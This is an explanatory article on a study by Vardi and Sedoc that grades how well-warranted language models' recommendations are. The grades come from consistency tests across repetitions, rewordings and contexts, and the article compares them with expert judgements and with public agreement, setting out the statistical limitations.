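A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets a Strong Warrant. The grade helps users decide what to check next. Someone with a Conditional Warrant for the laptop should find out what the student will study, while someone with a Basic Warrant need only avoid applying the advice to other groups.

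A single reversal is enough to fail a tier, so even a model that prefers the laptop 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing in ten repetitions. But the test can also be too lenient, because it covers only some contexts. If the recommendation should change in a tenth of all reasonable narrower contexts, eight randomly chosen contexts have a 43% chance of including none of those. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a limited set of contexts can overstate support.

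Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the altered questions. To check them, 18 people compared 24 alterations with the originals, and the majority's classification matched the intended tier for 23. Individual judgements varied more. For wordings meant to be equivalent, 21.5% of judgements did not describe the two questions as equally broad, so even in this tier some pairs may not be equivalent.

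The 40 questions with expert grades form ten sets of four, with one question for each grade. Subject experts wrote five sets, and Vardi and Sedoc wrote the other five and had experts review them. GPT-5.6 Sol's grades matched the experts' exactly for 60% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 Nano's did for 30%. Assigning the grades at random within each set would match 25% on average.

The experts also named the better option in each of the 30 questions that deserved more than No Warrant. Whenever a model earned more than No Warrant on one of these questions, it recommended the option the experts had named. This is the closest the study comes to testing correctness. To show that the grade separates good recommendations from bad ones, testers would also need to know how often the models agreed with the experts when the models earned No Warrant.

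The larger dataset has 100 everyday and professional questions on 22 topics. Vardi and Sedoc recruited 63 people, about 21 of whom answered each question without seeing any model's recommendation. If n₁ people choose one option and n₂ the other, their agreement is

c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The table shows how many questions got each grade and the rank correlation between the grades and c.

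| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Correlation with agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 0.585 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.369 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.145 |

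All the correlations except the last are statistically significant. Most of the information came from the early tiers. Adding the tests of equivalent wording to simple repetition explained significantly more of the variation in people's agreement for six of the seven models. Adding narrower contexts did so for four models, and adding wider contexts did so for none, although few recommendations got far enough for the last tier to matter.

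The grades also contain information that the models' stated confidence does not. Asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 Mini both reported 100% confidence, but changed their recommendations when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its answer on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but gave the same recommendation in every test.

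Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model that rarely changes its recommendations could receive a grade of Strong Warrant for all of them. They suggest first testing each model on a varied set of questions to see whether its grades are uniformly high or low.

### Can agreement among people replace correctness?

Vardi and Sedoc treat people's agreement as related to good support for a recommendation, not as proof that it is correct. c cannot provide such proof because it measures only how far people agree with one another. If a model consistently recommended the opposite of what all 21 people chose, the question would still count in favour of the certificate.

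People can also disagree about questions that evidence can largely settle. A group of 22 people split 14 to 8 over whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, and 12 to 10 over whether a train or an electric car uses less energy per person. All seven models received at least Conditional Warrant on the first question, and five received Basic or Strong Warrant on the second. People probably disagreed because of what they know, not because the grounds for an answer are weak.

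Strong agreement does not guarantee a right answer either. If each of 21 people independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better option, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 17% of the time, and asking more people will lower that figure further. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may reproduce the same misconception in every test. The certificate and the survey would then agree, but both would be wrong.

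Another reason for caution is that matching experts' grades and correlating with public agreement do not seem to be interchangeable standards. GPT-5.6 Sol's grades matched the experts' most often, but their correlation with public agreement was lower than that of Claude Haiku 4.5's grades, which matched the experts' for only 37.5% of the questions. The two datasets contained different questions, so these results do not directly compare experts with the public.

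For triage, testers should therefore ask doctors, who know things most callers don't. Doctors can disagree too, as they did over the asthma case in the test of ChatGPT Health, and they can share mistakes from the same training or guidelines. Testers can reduce that risk by having doctors judge cases separately and give reasons, and by checking their judgements against patients' outcomes where these are known.
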